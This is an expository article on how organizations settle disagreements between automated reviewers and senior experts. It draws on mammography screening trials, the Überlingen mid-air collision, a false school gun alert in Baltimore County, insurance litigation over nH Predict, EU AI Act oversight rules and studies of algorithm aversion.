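# Resolving Disagreements Between Automated Reviewers and Senior Human Experts

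## What it means for an automated reviewer to contradict an expert

An automated reviewer is software, including an AI model, that judges a case or a piece of work and reports what it finds. Hospitals use it on scans, security firms use it on code, and researchers use it on papers before and after publication. Sometimes its report contradicts an expert whose judgment would normally settle the matter. Someone then has to decide which judgment to accept, usually before anyone can know which is right.

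The New York Times' *Using AI to detect breast cancer that doctors miss* (2023) describes one such case, at a county hospital in Kecskemét, Hungary. Two radiologists had seen no sign of cancer in a woman's mammogram, but software had circled several areas of the same image in red. Éva Ambrózay, a radiologist with more than two decades of experience, studied the circled areas, said "This is something", and called the woman back for a biopsy. She had to choose between her two colleagues' reading and the software's result without knowing which was right, and the biopsy had still not been done when the newspaper published its report.

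This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. Each circled area is a *finding*, a reviewer's specific claim that something is wrong or needs action. The two radiologists are *senior experts* because their training, record or rank normally gives their judgment authority in the organization. Bringing in Ambrózay was *arbitration*, in which another person or panel settles a disagreement. Ambrózay held the *decision right*, the recognized authority to settle a case when reviewers disagree. Sending the woman home would have been an *override*, a decision against what the automated reviewer reported or recommended. The biopsy supplies the *ground truth*, the later or independent fact that people use to score both judgments. If it shows no cancer, the software's finding was a *false alarm*. If it shows cancer, each of the first two radiologists had a *miss*, a real problem that a reviewer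 did not report.

People show *algorithm aversion* when they give a machine's judgment less weight than its accuracy warrants, and *automation bias* when they give it more.

A senior expert's opinion is not ground truth, and experts regularly contradict each other even when no software is involved. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that in a Norwegian screening program where two radiologists read every scan independently, one of the two had scored the scan negative in 23% of the cancers that screening found.

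### Three kinds of contradiction

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes cases at four Hungarian screening sites in which software flagged scans that experts had cleared. Two radiologists first read each scan without AI. The software then picked out suspicious scans among those both had cleared, and one of three additional readers, who averaged 25,000 scans a year, reviewed each of these. Among the 15,953 women screened this way between July 2022 and January 2023, the software flagged 1,186 scans that the radiologists had cleared. The additional readers recalled 48 of the women, and 11 had cancer. Pairs of radiologists, each with at least 14 years of screening experience, had missed these 11 cancers, while more than 1,100 other flags led to no cancer diagnosis.

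An automated reviewer can also contradict an expert by clearing what the expert reports, though this case gets less attention. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, counted both kinds of disagreement at 12 German sites. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of the tagged scans to a consensus conference anyway, and 20 of those women had cancer. The software also displayed an alert in 2,233 cases after a radiologist had seen nothing suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of the women had cancer. About 1 in 11 alerts therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 1 in 400 of the scans that radiologists sent to conference despite a normal tag.

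Those odds do not hold everywhere. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* reports that a different trial run at one British site produced 1,135 scans that only the software flagged, which led to one recall and no cancers. Among the 139 scans that only radiologists flagged, there were eight cancers. A hospital that trusted the software as the German site did would have done badly there.

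An all-clear is also harder to dispute than an alarm because it marks no area to inspect. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) warns radiologists that a clean AI result can weaken their own search of the image. The radiologists in the research it covers handled false alarms fairly well.

Sometimes the software and the expert agree on the facts but differ on what to do. Suppose both put the chance of cancer at 3%, but the software is set to recall at 2% and the radiologist would recall at 5%. Looking at the image again won't settle the disagreement. Such disputes are easily mistaken for factual ones because a flag combines an estimate with a threshold that somebody chose. Before live use, the Hungarian sites moved their software to a stricter setting to suit their workload, and the share of scans it flagged fell from about 11% to 7.4%. The women screened were much the same, but it now took stronger suspicion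 to justify a second look.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes discusses an older example, the choice of a bullet for the Denver police. Ballistics experts can measure what a bullet does to a body, but their expertise gives them no special authority over how much injury to accept in exchange for stopping power.

### What each mistake costs

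When the reviewer reports a problem and the expert denies it, one of them is right, and the organization either acts on the finding or does not. If the problem is real, acting on the finding fixes something the expert had approved. If nobody acts, the damage occurs and there will be a record that somebody was warned. If the finding is a false alarm, acting on it wastes work and may do harm, while dismissing it wastes only the time spent looking into it.

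The two possible mistakes seldom do equal harm. Let *M* be the harm from leaving a real problem alone, *C* the harm from acting on a false alarm, and *p* the probability that the finding is correct. Acting does less harm on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *M*). If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a needless check, the break-even point is 1 in 21, a little under 5%. In that case, an expert who is 90% sure that a finding is wrong would still be wrong to ignore it, because the remaining 10% chance that it is correct is above the break-even point.

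The break-even point depends, though, on what acting on an alert involves. In the German program, a radiologist spent a median of 99 seconds on a scan with an alert, against 30 seconds on a scan that the software had left unclassified, so a false alert that leads only to a closer look takes little time. Recall is a greater burden, and of the 541 women whom the program recalled after a radiologist accepted an alert, 337 were not diagnosed with cancer. Where acting means stopping a drug that the patient needs, a false alarm may do more harm than a miss.

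### How many findings are correct

The probability *p* depends on how common real problems are, which people often leave out. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 items, of which 50 are flawed. It catches 80% of the flawed items and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flawed items | Sound items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags the item | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Reviewer does not flag it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
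| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 findings, 40 are correct, or about 30%. This share is the reviewer's *positive predictive value*. It surprises people who know that the reviewer catches 80% of flaws, but that rate is a share of only the 50 flawed items. The 135 findings also include 95 false ones, because the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound items.

A reviewer's positive predictive value depends heavily on how common flaws are. With 10 flawed items in 1,000 instead of 50, the same reviewer produces 8 correct findings and 99 false alarms, and its positive predictive value drops to about 7%. With 200 flawed items, the value rises to 67%. With the original 50, catching every flaw would raise it only to 34%, while wrongly flagging 2% of sound items instead of 10% would raise it to 68%. When flaws are rare, reducing false alarms improves the credibility of a finding more than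 raising the catch rate does.

Real rates can be worse than the invented ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 scans from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up to determine who had cancer. The system caught 54.1% of the cancers and correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer. The first radiologist to read each scan caught 43.7% and cleared 95.2%. Taken with the reported detection rates, these figures imply roughly 17 cancers per 1,000 women. Out of those 1,000, the system would flag about 9 women with cancer and 56 without, a positive predictive value of around 14%. The radiologist's is also around 14%. About six in seven alarms are therefore false for both, so the share of false alarms is not a reason for a radiologist to trust the software less than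 a colleague's first reading.

Published figures on these disagreements may count only the findings that somebody acted on. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report results from a Swedish trial. The positive predictive value was 22% for scans that only the software had flagged (19 cancers among 86 women recalled) and 3.4% for scans that only one radiologist had flagged (9 among 263). When every flag is counted, including those dismissed in the consensus discussion, the percentages fall to 1.0% and 0.5%, and the software's advantage shrinks from about sixfold to twofold. These lower percentages are minimums, because women who are not recalled don't get a biopsy.

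For some automated reviewers, nobody can calculate how likely a complaint is to be right. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. But Litvak did not measure false positives, so the experiment provides an equivalent of the table's 80% but not of its 10%.

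### From formulas to written objections

Psychologists were arguing about machines and experts well before AI existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' forecasts of who would break parole or benefit from a treatment with forecasts from a formula. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reports that the formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one of 16 to 20 studies. The formulas were crude. One for parole scored 21 facts about a prisoner as 0 or 1 and added them up.

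Later work supported Meehl. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) summarizes a meta-analysis, published by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, of 136 comparisons between formulas and experts. The formula was better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were close in 48%, and the expert was clearly better in fewer than 6%.

Recht accepts the result but thinks the rules of the comparison heavily favored the formula. Meehl gave the expert and the formula the same data and scored both on their average success. Suppose that among people with identical data, a share *q* go on to break parole. A forecaster must give everyone in that group the same prediction *p*. If the penalty is the squared gap between prediction and outcome, the average penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best possible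 forecast is therefore the group's rate. As long as the future resembles the past, a formula built on past rates already estimates that rate well, so an expert has almost no room to do better.

The expert might know a fact that isn't in the data. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. The formula still gives a 90% chance, but anyone who has seen the cast knows that is too high. Meehl granted this and proposed a strict test for experts who say "This one is different." He would count how often the expert had been right when saying so, and ignore the claim if that record was worse than the formula's. This seems the right test for an override today, though few experts could produce the count.

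Meehl confined the claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, and considered expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. That limit matters more now than it did in 1954, because automated reviewers now face open-ended questions, such as whether a mathematical proof holds or whether a safety assessment has overlooked something. The 136 comparisons are therefore weak evidence about AI models that read a whole document and write out what is wrong with it.

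Such models are now in regular use. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025), in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, describe one that checked papers before their authors submitted them to STOC 2026, a leading theory conference. *To Err Is Human* (2025) applies another to papers already published at AI venues. One language model lists objective mistakes, such as faulty mathematics, and a second rechecks each one and discards the false alarms.

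A written objection differs from a score because other people can check it. zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* recounts the case of Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev, who announced a long-sought way to build very short proofs that a computation was done correctly, which other cryptographers celebrated. Google's Gemini model, instructed to review the paper and then criticize its own review, reported a fatal gap. The paper's definition required two digests to match for every possible random choice, but the construction only made them match with high probability. Two outside cryptographers compared the passages and confirmed the gap, and Guan and Yogev withdrew the main claim. Nobody had to know or trust Gemini's track record to check the objection. If a formula had only given the paper a 70% chance of being wrong, the cryptographers would have had no specific claim to check.

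The same fluency makes a wrong objection more dangerous than a wrong score. A false alarm from an AI model can include definitions, section numbers and a chain of reasoning, and may take a specialist an afternoon to refute. People also rely on machines most where checking is hardest. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) found that people relied more on an algorithm's advice as the task got harder, though the task was only estimating the size of crowds in photographs. In the cryptography case, the model raised less relevant points along with the decisive one, and zkSecurity notes that the published account does not make clear whether any of its objections were false. If a reviewer of this kind performed like the one in the table, it would raise 95 false alarms, all as well written as its 40 correct findings.

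## Deciding in advance who makes the final decision

An organization that adopts an automated reviewer can decide in advance whose judgment will stand when the software and an expert disagree, or it can wait for the first dispute. If it waits, the higher-ranking person usually decides, or else whoever acts first does, and people will choose the rule already knowing which side they are on. Five rules cover most of the practical options, and organizations often combine them.

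### The available rules

The most familiar rule is that the expert decides and the software only advises. Meehl's broken leg is the best argument for it, since an expert may know a fact that is missing from the software's data. The rule also makes one identifiable person accountable for the result. But the expert is often judging an objection to his or her own work. The Hungarian screening sites avoided this by giving flagged scans to a different radiologist. If the original pairs had made the final decision, detecting the 11 women's cancers they had missed would have depended on their willingness to doubt their own readings.

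The opposite rule gives the software the final decision. Software is fast and applies the same standard to every case, regardless of anyone's rank, and for narrow, repeated questions the comparisons since Meehl favor it. The rule fails when a case is one the designers didn't anticipate and nobody present has the authority to stop the software. At the British site where the software alone flagged 1,135 scans, this rule would have recalled all of those women, none of whom is known to have had cancer.

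A third party can arbitrate instead, as happens in breast screening programs when two readers disagree. This works if the arbitrator is competent and independent of both sides. Arbitration requires a second specialist's time and is too slow for some decisions. Someone also has to refer the case, so a disagreement that nobody contests never reaches the arbitrator.

Under a two-key rule, work proceeds only if both parties agree. This suits a software release, where a day's delay does little harm, better than a hospital ward, where withholding a drug can injure the patient. The rule also needs a precise definition of "proceed", because the definition determines what happens when the parties disagree. For example, when only one of two readers finds a woman's scan suspicious, she is called back if "proceed" means sending her home, but she doesn't get a biopsy if it means doing one.

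Finally, the expert can make the decision but be required to answer the finding in writing before closing the case. A reply takes a few minutes to write and gives the next person an explanation to check. But if most findings are false alarms, experts will soon paste in stock replies. Linux kernel developers have already argued over whether to make replies to automated comments compulsory. A senior expert can also argue persuasively against a correct finding.

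The harm done by a missed flaw or a false alarm matters more to this choice than any general view about machines. In the earlier example, the software reviews 1,000 items, 50 of them flawed. Suppose an expert catches 70% of the flawed items, wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, and makes mistakes independently of the software. The last two columns show the total harm, counting one false alarm as one unit.

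| Rule | Flawed items stopped | Sound items stopped | Total harm if a miss equals a false alarm | Total harm if a miss is 20 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert decides | 35 | 48 | 63 | 348 |
| Machine decides | 40 | 95 | 105 | 295 |
| Either can stop an item | 47 | 138 | 141 | 198 |
| Both must flag an item to stop it | 28 | 5 | 27 | 445 |

Letting either party stop an item is the worst of these rules when the two mistakes are equally bad, and the best when a miss is 20 times worse. Requiring both to flag it is the best rule in the first case and the worst in the second. Real reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, which makes the differences between the rules smaller than the table shows. The table leaves out arbitration because its results depend on how well the arbitrator judges, and written replies because their results depend on whether writing one changes the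 expert's mind.

### Überlingen, 2002

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which first warns a crew of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The units on two approaching aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official inquiry by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, one controller was on duty while a colleague rested, a night-time practice that management had tolerated for years.

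The controller noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he ordered the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet, and its crew began descending. Seven seconds after his order, TCAS issued "climb" in the Tupolev's cockpit and "descend" in the 757's. The 757's captain switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and descended. According to the cockpit transcript in the BFU appendices, one member of the Tupolev's crew said "It says 'climb'", and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending. The controller then repeated his order, which the aviation journalist David Learmount suggests may have confirmed their decision. TCAS later issued "increase climb", which the crew also ignored.

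Thirteen seconds before the collision, the 757's crew told the Zurich controller that they were descending. He had already given both of his orders by then, so he had been directing one aircraft without knowing what TCAS had instructed the other to do. The planes collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

The controller's order would probably have worked if the 757 had stayed level, because the Tupolev would have passed beneath it. The two TCAS instructions would probably also have worked if both crews had followed them. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

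The BFU inquiry listed the Tupolev crew's maneuver among the immediate causes, but it also blamed the rules, which it found "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) reports that American pilots already had a clear instruction to put TCAS first, while the international rules did not address the conflict. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people nearly collided in almost the same way.

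The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets flying standards, clarified the rule in 2003. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never maneuver against it. A controller who learns of an advisory must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The BFU, quoted by FlightGlobal, reasoned that the system's design allows only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it.

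This rule suits a cockpit partly because time is so short. The collision came 36 seconds after the first advisory, too soon for arbitration or a written reply. The shortage of time means that either TCAS or the controller must decide alone, but it doesn't settle which. TCAS is the better choice because it coordinates the two aircraft directly and updates about once a second, whereas a controller has a slower radar picture and has to speak to each crew in turn. Coordination matters even more than time. A crew choosing whether to climb or descend needs to know what the other crew will do, so a rule that both crews reliably follow can be safer than each crew using its own good judgment.

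Obeying a false advisory usually means a brief change of altitude, while ignoring a correct one may kill everyone on both planes. By the break-even formula, a crew should therefore obey even if the advisory is probably wrong.

Few other disputes between experts and software are like this one. TCAS uses measured positions to solve one narrow problem, how to avoid a collision, and the rule gives it no authority over the route or the destination. A radiologist reviewing a flagged scan can take an hour over it and doesn't have to coordinate her response with a second radiologist.

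### Baltimore County, 2025

The schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, did have a rule. Their cameras feed a system called Omnilert, which sends an alert when an image appears to show a gun. Trained staff in the school system's safety department then validate or cancel the alert, and only validated alerts go to the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says that principals and others receive the same notifications "for awareness purposes". On paper, this was a two-key rule for sending police, since the software had to flag a gun and a human reviewer had to confirm it.

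On October 20, 2025, at 7:04 p.m., the system flagged Taki Allen, a student sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. By 7:06 the director of school safety, a safety manager and a facilitator from the police department had reviewed the image and canceled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the canceled alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Classes were long over, so the officer called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. The officers found a Doritos bag. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that they had pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

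Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of its report, found that 15 people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The principal had opened the alert as a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators wrote that zooming in on a phone could lead a user to overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after speaking with police, who by then had cleared the grounds. School officials told the investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but they could not produce attendance records.

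According to *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, an account of the case on the governance blog Bureau of AI, the inspector general found that the school's delegation process did not stop the principal from acting on an alert that the designated reviewers had canceled. The school system had given certain people the power to cancel an alert without making their decision binding. Others could still call the police about it, and the precinct had no step for checking whether the alert was still active.

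A principal who thinks a student may have a gun has good reason to worry about staying silent. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports that a student wounded in Nashville in January 2025 is suing the same vendor, Omnilert, alleging that it failed to detect the shooter's handgun. But this alert was very unlikely to be correct. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required police, and three people had just looked at this one and rejected it. The principal's message reportedly described the object as "maybe not" a gun. A false alarm was also dangerous because it sent armed officers toward teenagers.

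The principal would have had a better case with new evidence, such as a witness who had seen a weapon. An enlarged copy of the picture the reviewers had already judged is not new evidence. A sound protocol would let anyone reopen a canceled alert by taking new evidence to the people who canceled it, and would keep an emergency line for anyone who sees a gun in person.

Some of the most serious claims are still allegations. On November 17, 2026, Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a press release from the group representing the students, alleges that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun on campus, that Omnilert's staff missed the error and that school officials knew the system regularly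 produced false alerts. If the alert did give a 90% probability, that figure was a poor guide, because so few alerts had ever needed police. The students also allege that officers ordered all four to their knees and handcuffed them. According to the complaint, the bag of chips triggered the alert, whereas the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand. The inspector general found no racial bias in the system's alert, but Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part.

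The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with the vendor's app and training staff twice a year, and the school system accepted these recommendations. The students' lawyers go further, proposing on their *Omnilert* case page that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. The dispatcher's check seems the most valuable of these proposals because it would work even when a principal misses a text message.

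### Insurers, treating doctors and nH Predict

In health insurance, the expert who disagrees with the software often works for a different organization from the one using it. A hospital patient's doctor may recommend four weeks in a nursing facility, but the insurer decides how much of that to pay for. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has used a program called nH Predict in its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the federal insurance for older people. The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital.

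Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarizes their claim that the company used nH Predict to deny care in violation of their insurance agreements. The families also allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions. Optum, the UnitedHealth division responsible for the tool, denies this. A spokesperson said in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the tool is a guide for informing families and caregivers, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan.

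The company says its rule is that people decide and the software advises. But InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that the news site STAT found, from internal documents, that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Employees had almost no freedom to disagree if the goal applied to each patient. They had some if it applied to an average over many patients, but an extra week for one patient would have to be offset by shorter stays for others. In either case, such a target can turn the software's advice into a decision even if the written rule stays the same.

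Online accounts of this story often cite a 90% error rate. According to the complaint, that figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't measure how often the algorithm is wrong. It does show a weakness of arbitration, which didn't help people who never requested it.

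No court has decided whether nH Predict made the decisions. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let the contract claims continue. On March 9, 2026, the court granted all or part of the plaintiffs' document requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Albarazi (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth Must Reveal Nitty-Gritty In Claim Denial AI Case* that UnitedHealth must disclose, among other records, those on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until mid-September 2026 to present their experts on whether the case can proceed as a class action. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add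 a new defense (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The law doesn't stop insurers from letting software approve care automatically, so it restricts software only where mistakes would hurt patients. That seems right, since a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

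Federal rules override most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so the law probably would not protect patients like those in the UnitedHealth case. It also requires a professional's review but sets no minimum time for one. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months after a computer system flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed that account. A review that short could satisfy a rule requiring a doctor's signature, but hardly one requiring the doctor to consider the patient's history. A regulator would need the insurer's timing records to tell a review that brief from a longer one.

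### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own automation bias, disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

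This gives a human the power to override the machine, but it does not require a human to examine every result, and Article 14 gives little guidance on whose decision stands when two humans disagree about a result. The Baltimore alert might have met the override requirement, since a human reviewer did reverse it. The act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

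These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices. The later date covers most software that reads mammograms. A rule like the one for TCAS, under which the human must not override the system, would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, but the act leaves aviation equipment largely to aviation law.

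### What jurors blame doctors for

A hospital's written rules may let doctors reject the software's advice, but doctors will do so less often if they expect a jury to punish them for it. Two experiments have tested how ordinary people assign blame.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system advised a doctor on treatment and the patient came to harm. The stories varied in whether the AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, and in whether the doctor accepted the advice. Participants judged how reasonable the doctor's decision was. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less blame than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect doctors.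 Participants weighed both customary practice and the AI's advice, so a doctor was safest when the two agreed and the doctor followed both.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, studied a situation closer to a disputed finding. Participants read about a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed (652 people) or a cancer (682 people). Some read that no AI was involved, others that the AI had also missed the problem, and others that the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The table shows the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist.

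| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |

A radiologist who had overridden a correct AI finding therefore fared much worse than one who had missed the same problem without AI. When the AI had also missed the problem, the radiologist had no clear advantage over one working without AI, since the small differences could easily be chance. When the AI had found the problem in the brain-bleed case, 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with just under half of those who were also told how often the AI's positive results were wrong. A hospital that measures its software's positive predictive value can give a jury a reason why a careful doctor might have dismissed an alert.

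The participants read short stories alone, with no lawyers, expert witnesses or deliberation, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. They also knew that the patient had been harmed. The experiment did not include the opposite mistake, in which a radiologist accepts a false alarm and orders an unnecessary scan, which patients have less reason to sue over. If real juries behave similarly, a radiologist protecting herself from lawsuits will accept alerts that she believes are false. The hospital's rule will still give her the final decision, but in practice she will defer to the machine more often than the rule suggests. This may help patients when the alert is for a brain bleed, because a missed bleed is so much worse than an extra scan, but it could harm them when the finding leads to surgery.

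### Does the responsible person have to decide?

Defenders of the expert's authority often argue that whoever is held responsible for a result must also make the decision. One reason is fairness, since it seems wrong to punish a doctor for a software decision that the hospital forbade her to change. The other is incentives, since people who will be blamed for a mistake have reason to be careful.

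The fairness point is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the expert should decide, because moving the blame would address it equally well. An airline captain remains responsible for the aircraft but has almost no discretion once the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issues an advisory. Few people consider this arrangement unfair to captains, who answer for following the procedure, while regulators and manufacturers answer for whether the procedure is any good.

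The incentive argument is weaker than it looks because people who expect blame tend to make the decision that is easiest to defend, and the jury experiments suggest that this can differ from the decision most likely to be right. A doctor with full authority and full liability may reject good nonstandard advice because following custom is legally safer, or accept a bad alert because a record of overriding it would look bad in court.

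The usual reply is that responsibility means little without real power to judge. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to crush in a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and the system's reputation survives. If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's doctors were in roughly this position, because their names were on the denials but they had only about a second to disagree with each one. An employee with a 1% target would be in a similar position.

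But the reply can turn into an excuse. The officers who answered the Kenwood call could have asked where the report came from, and the students' lawyers argue that an AI alert does not relieve police of the duty to judge the evidence themselves. Even a few minutes and a telephone give a person some power to judge. Whether an expert has enough power depends on whether they saw the evidence, had time to study it and could have disagreed without being penalized. If the expert lacks that power, the organization should admit that the software is deciding and hold the managers who arranged this responsible for the software's mistakes.

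## Why experts reject or follow a machine's advice

An expert who is free to disagree with a machine can still dismiss good advice or accept bad advice. Experiments have produced both errors. Which error is more likely depends a good deal on what people have seen the machine get wrong and on how hard its advice is to check.

### Losing faith after a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave 361 people the application details of real business-school students and asked them to predict each student's class rank. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same details. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions and how each student had actually ranked. Another group made 15 predictions themselves and got the same feedback. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to have a cash bonus for predicting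 ten more students' ranks depend on the model's predictions or their own.

The model's predictions for the bonus round were off by 22 percentile points on average, and the participants' were off by 27. Yet people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform them. Seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it, but seeing their own larger errors did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves.

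Four more studies gave similar results. In two of them, people ranked American states by airline traffic, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another, participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so wounded pride can't fully explain the results. It may still contribute, because people bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's predictions than when it was their own.

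Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, but it was a mistake to penalize only the model, because human forecasters also fell short of expectations. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly, and it placed about six. They expected human forecasters to place 17, and the forecasters placed about two.

Automated reviewers are very vulnerable to this reaction because an expert discovers a false alarm as soon as she checks it, but may not learn of her own misses for months, if ever.

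In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers tested a partial remedy, which was to let people adjust a model's forecasts. They asked 288 people to forecast how 20 high-school students had scored on a math test. Participants could use a model that was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When they had to use its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. The model was chosen by 71% of participants when the limit was 10 points, 71% when it was 5 and 68% when it was 2, compared with 47% when no adjustment was allowed.

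Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts did better, but only because more of them used the model. Giving people more freedom to adjust helped less. In a version of the task about airline traffic, people who could change ten of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked were no more accurate than people who could change none.

It is unclear how to apply this to a reviewer whose findings are mostly yes or no, since a decision to recall a patient can't be adjusted by two points. An organization might let the expert set a finding's severity or change its wording, but not delete it. This would probably raise acceptance whether or not the findings were good, so it makes sense only for a reviewer with a proven record.

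### Weight of advice

A choice between person and machine hides partial influence, as when an expert moves some of the way toward the machine's answer. To measure that, researchers ask for an estimate, give advice, and ask again. They then calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives advice that he weighs 163, and changes the guess to 152. The guess has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 9/20, or 0.45. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. If the adviser is one other person picked at random, averaging the two estimates, a weight of 0.5, is generally most accurate. People usually give advice a weight of about 0.30 to 0.35.

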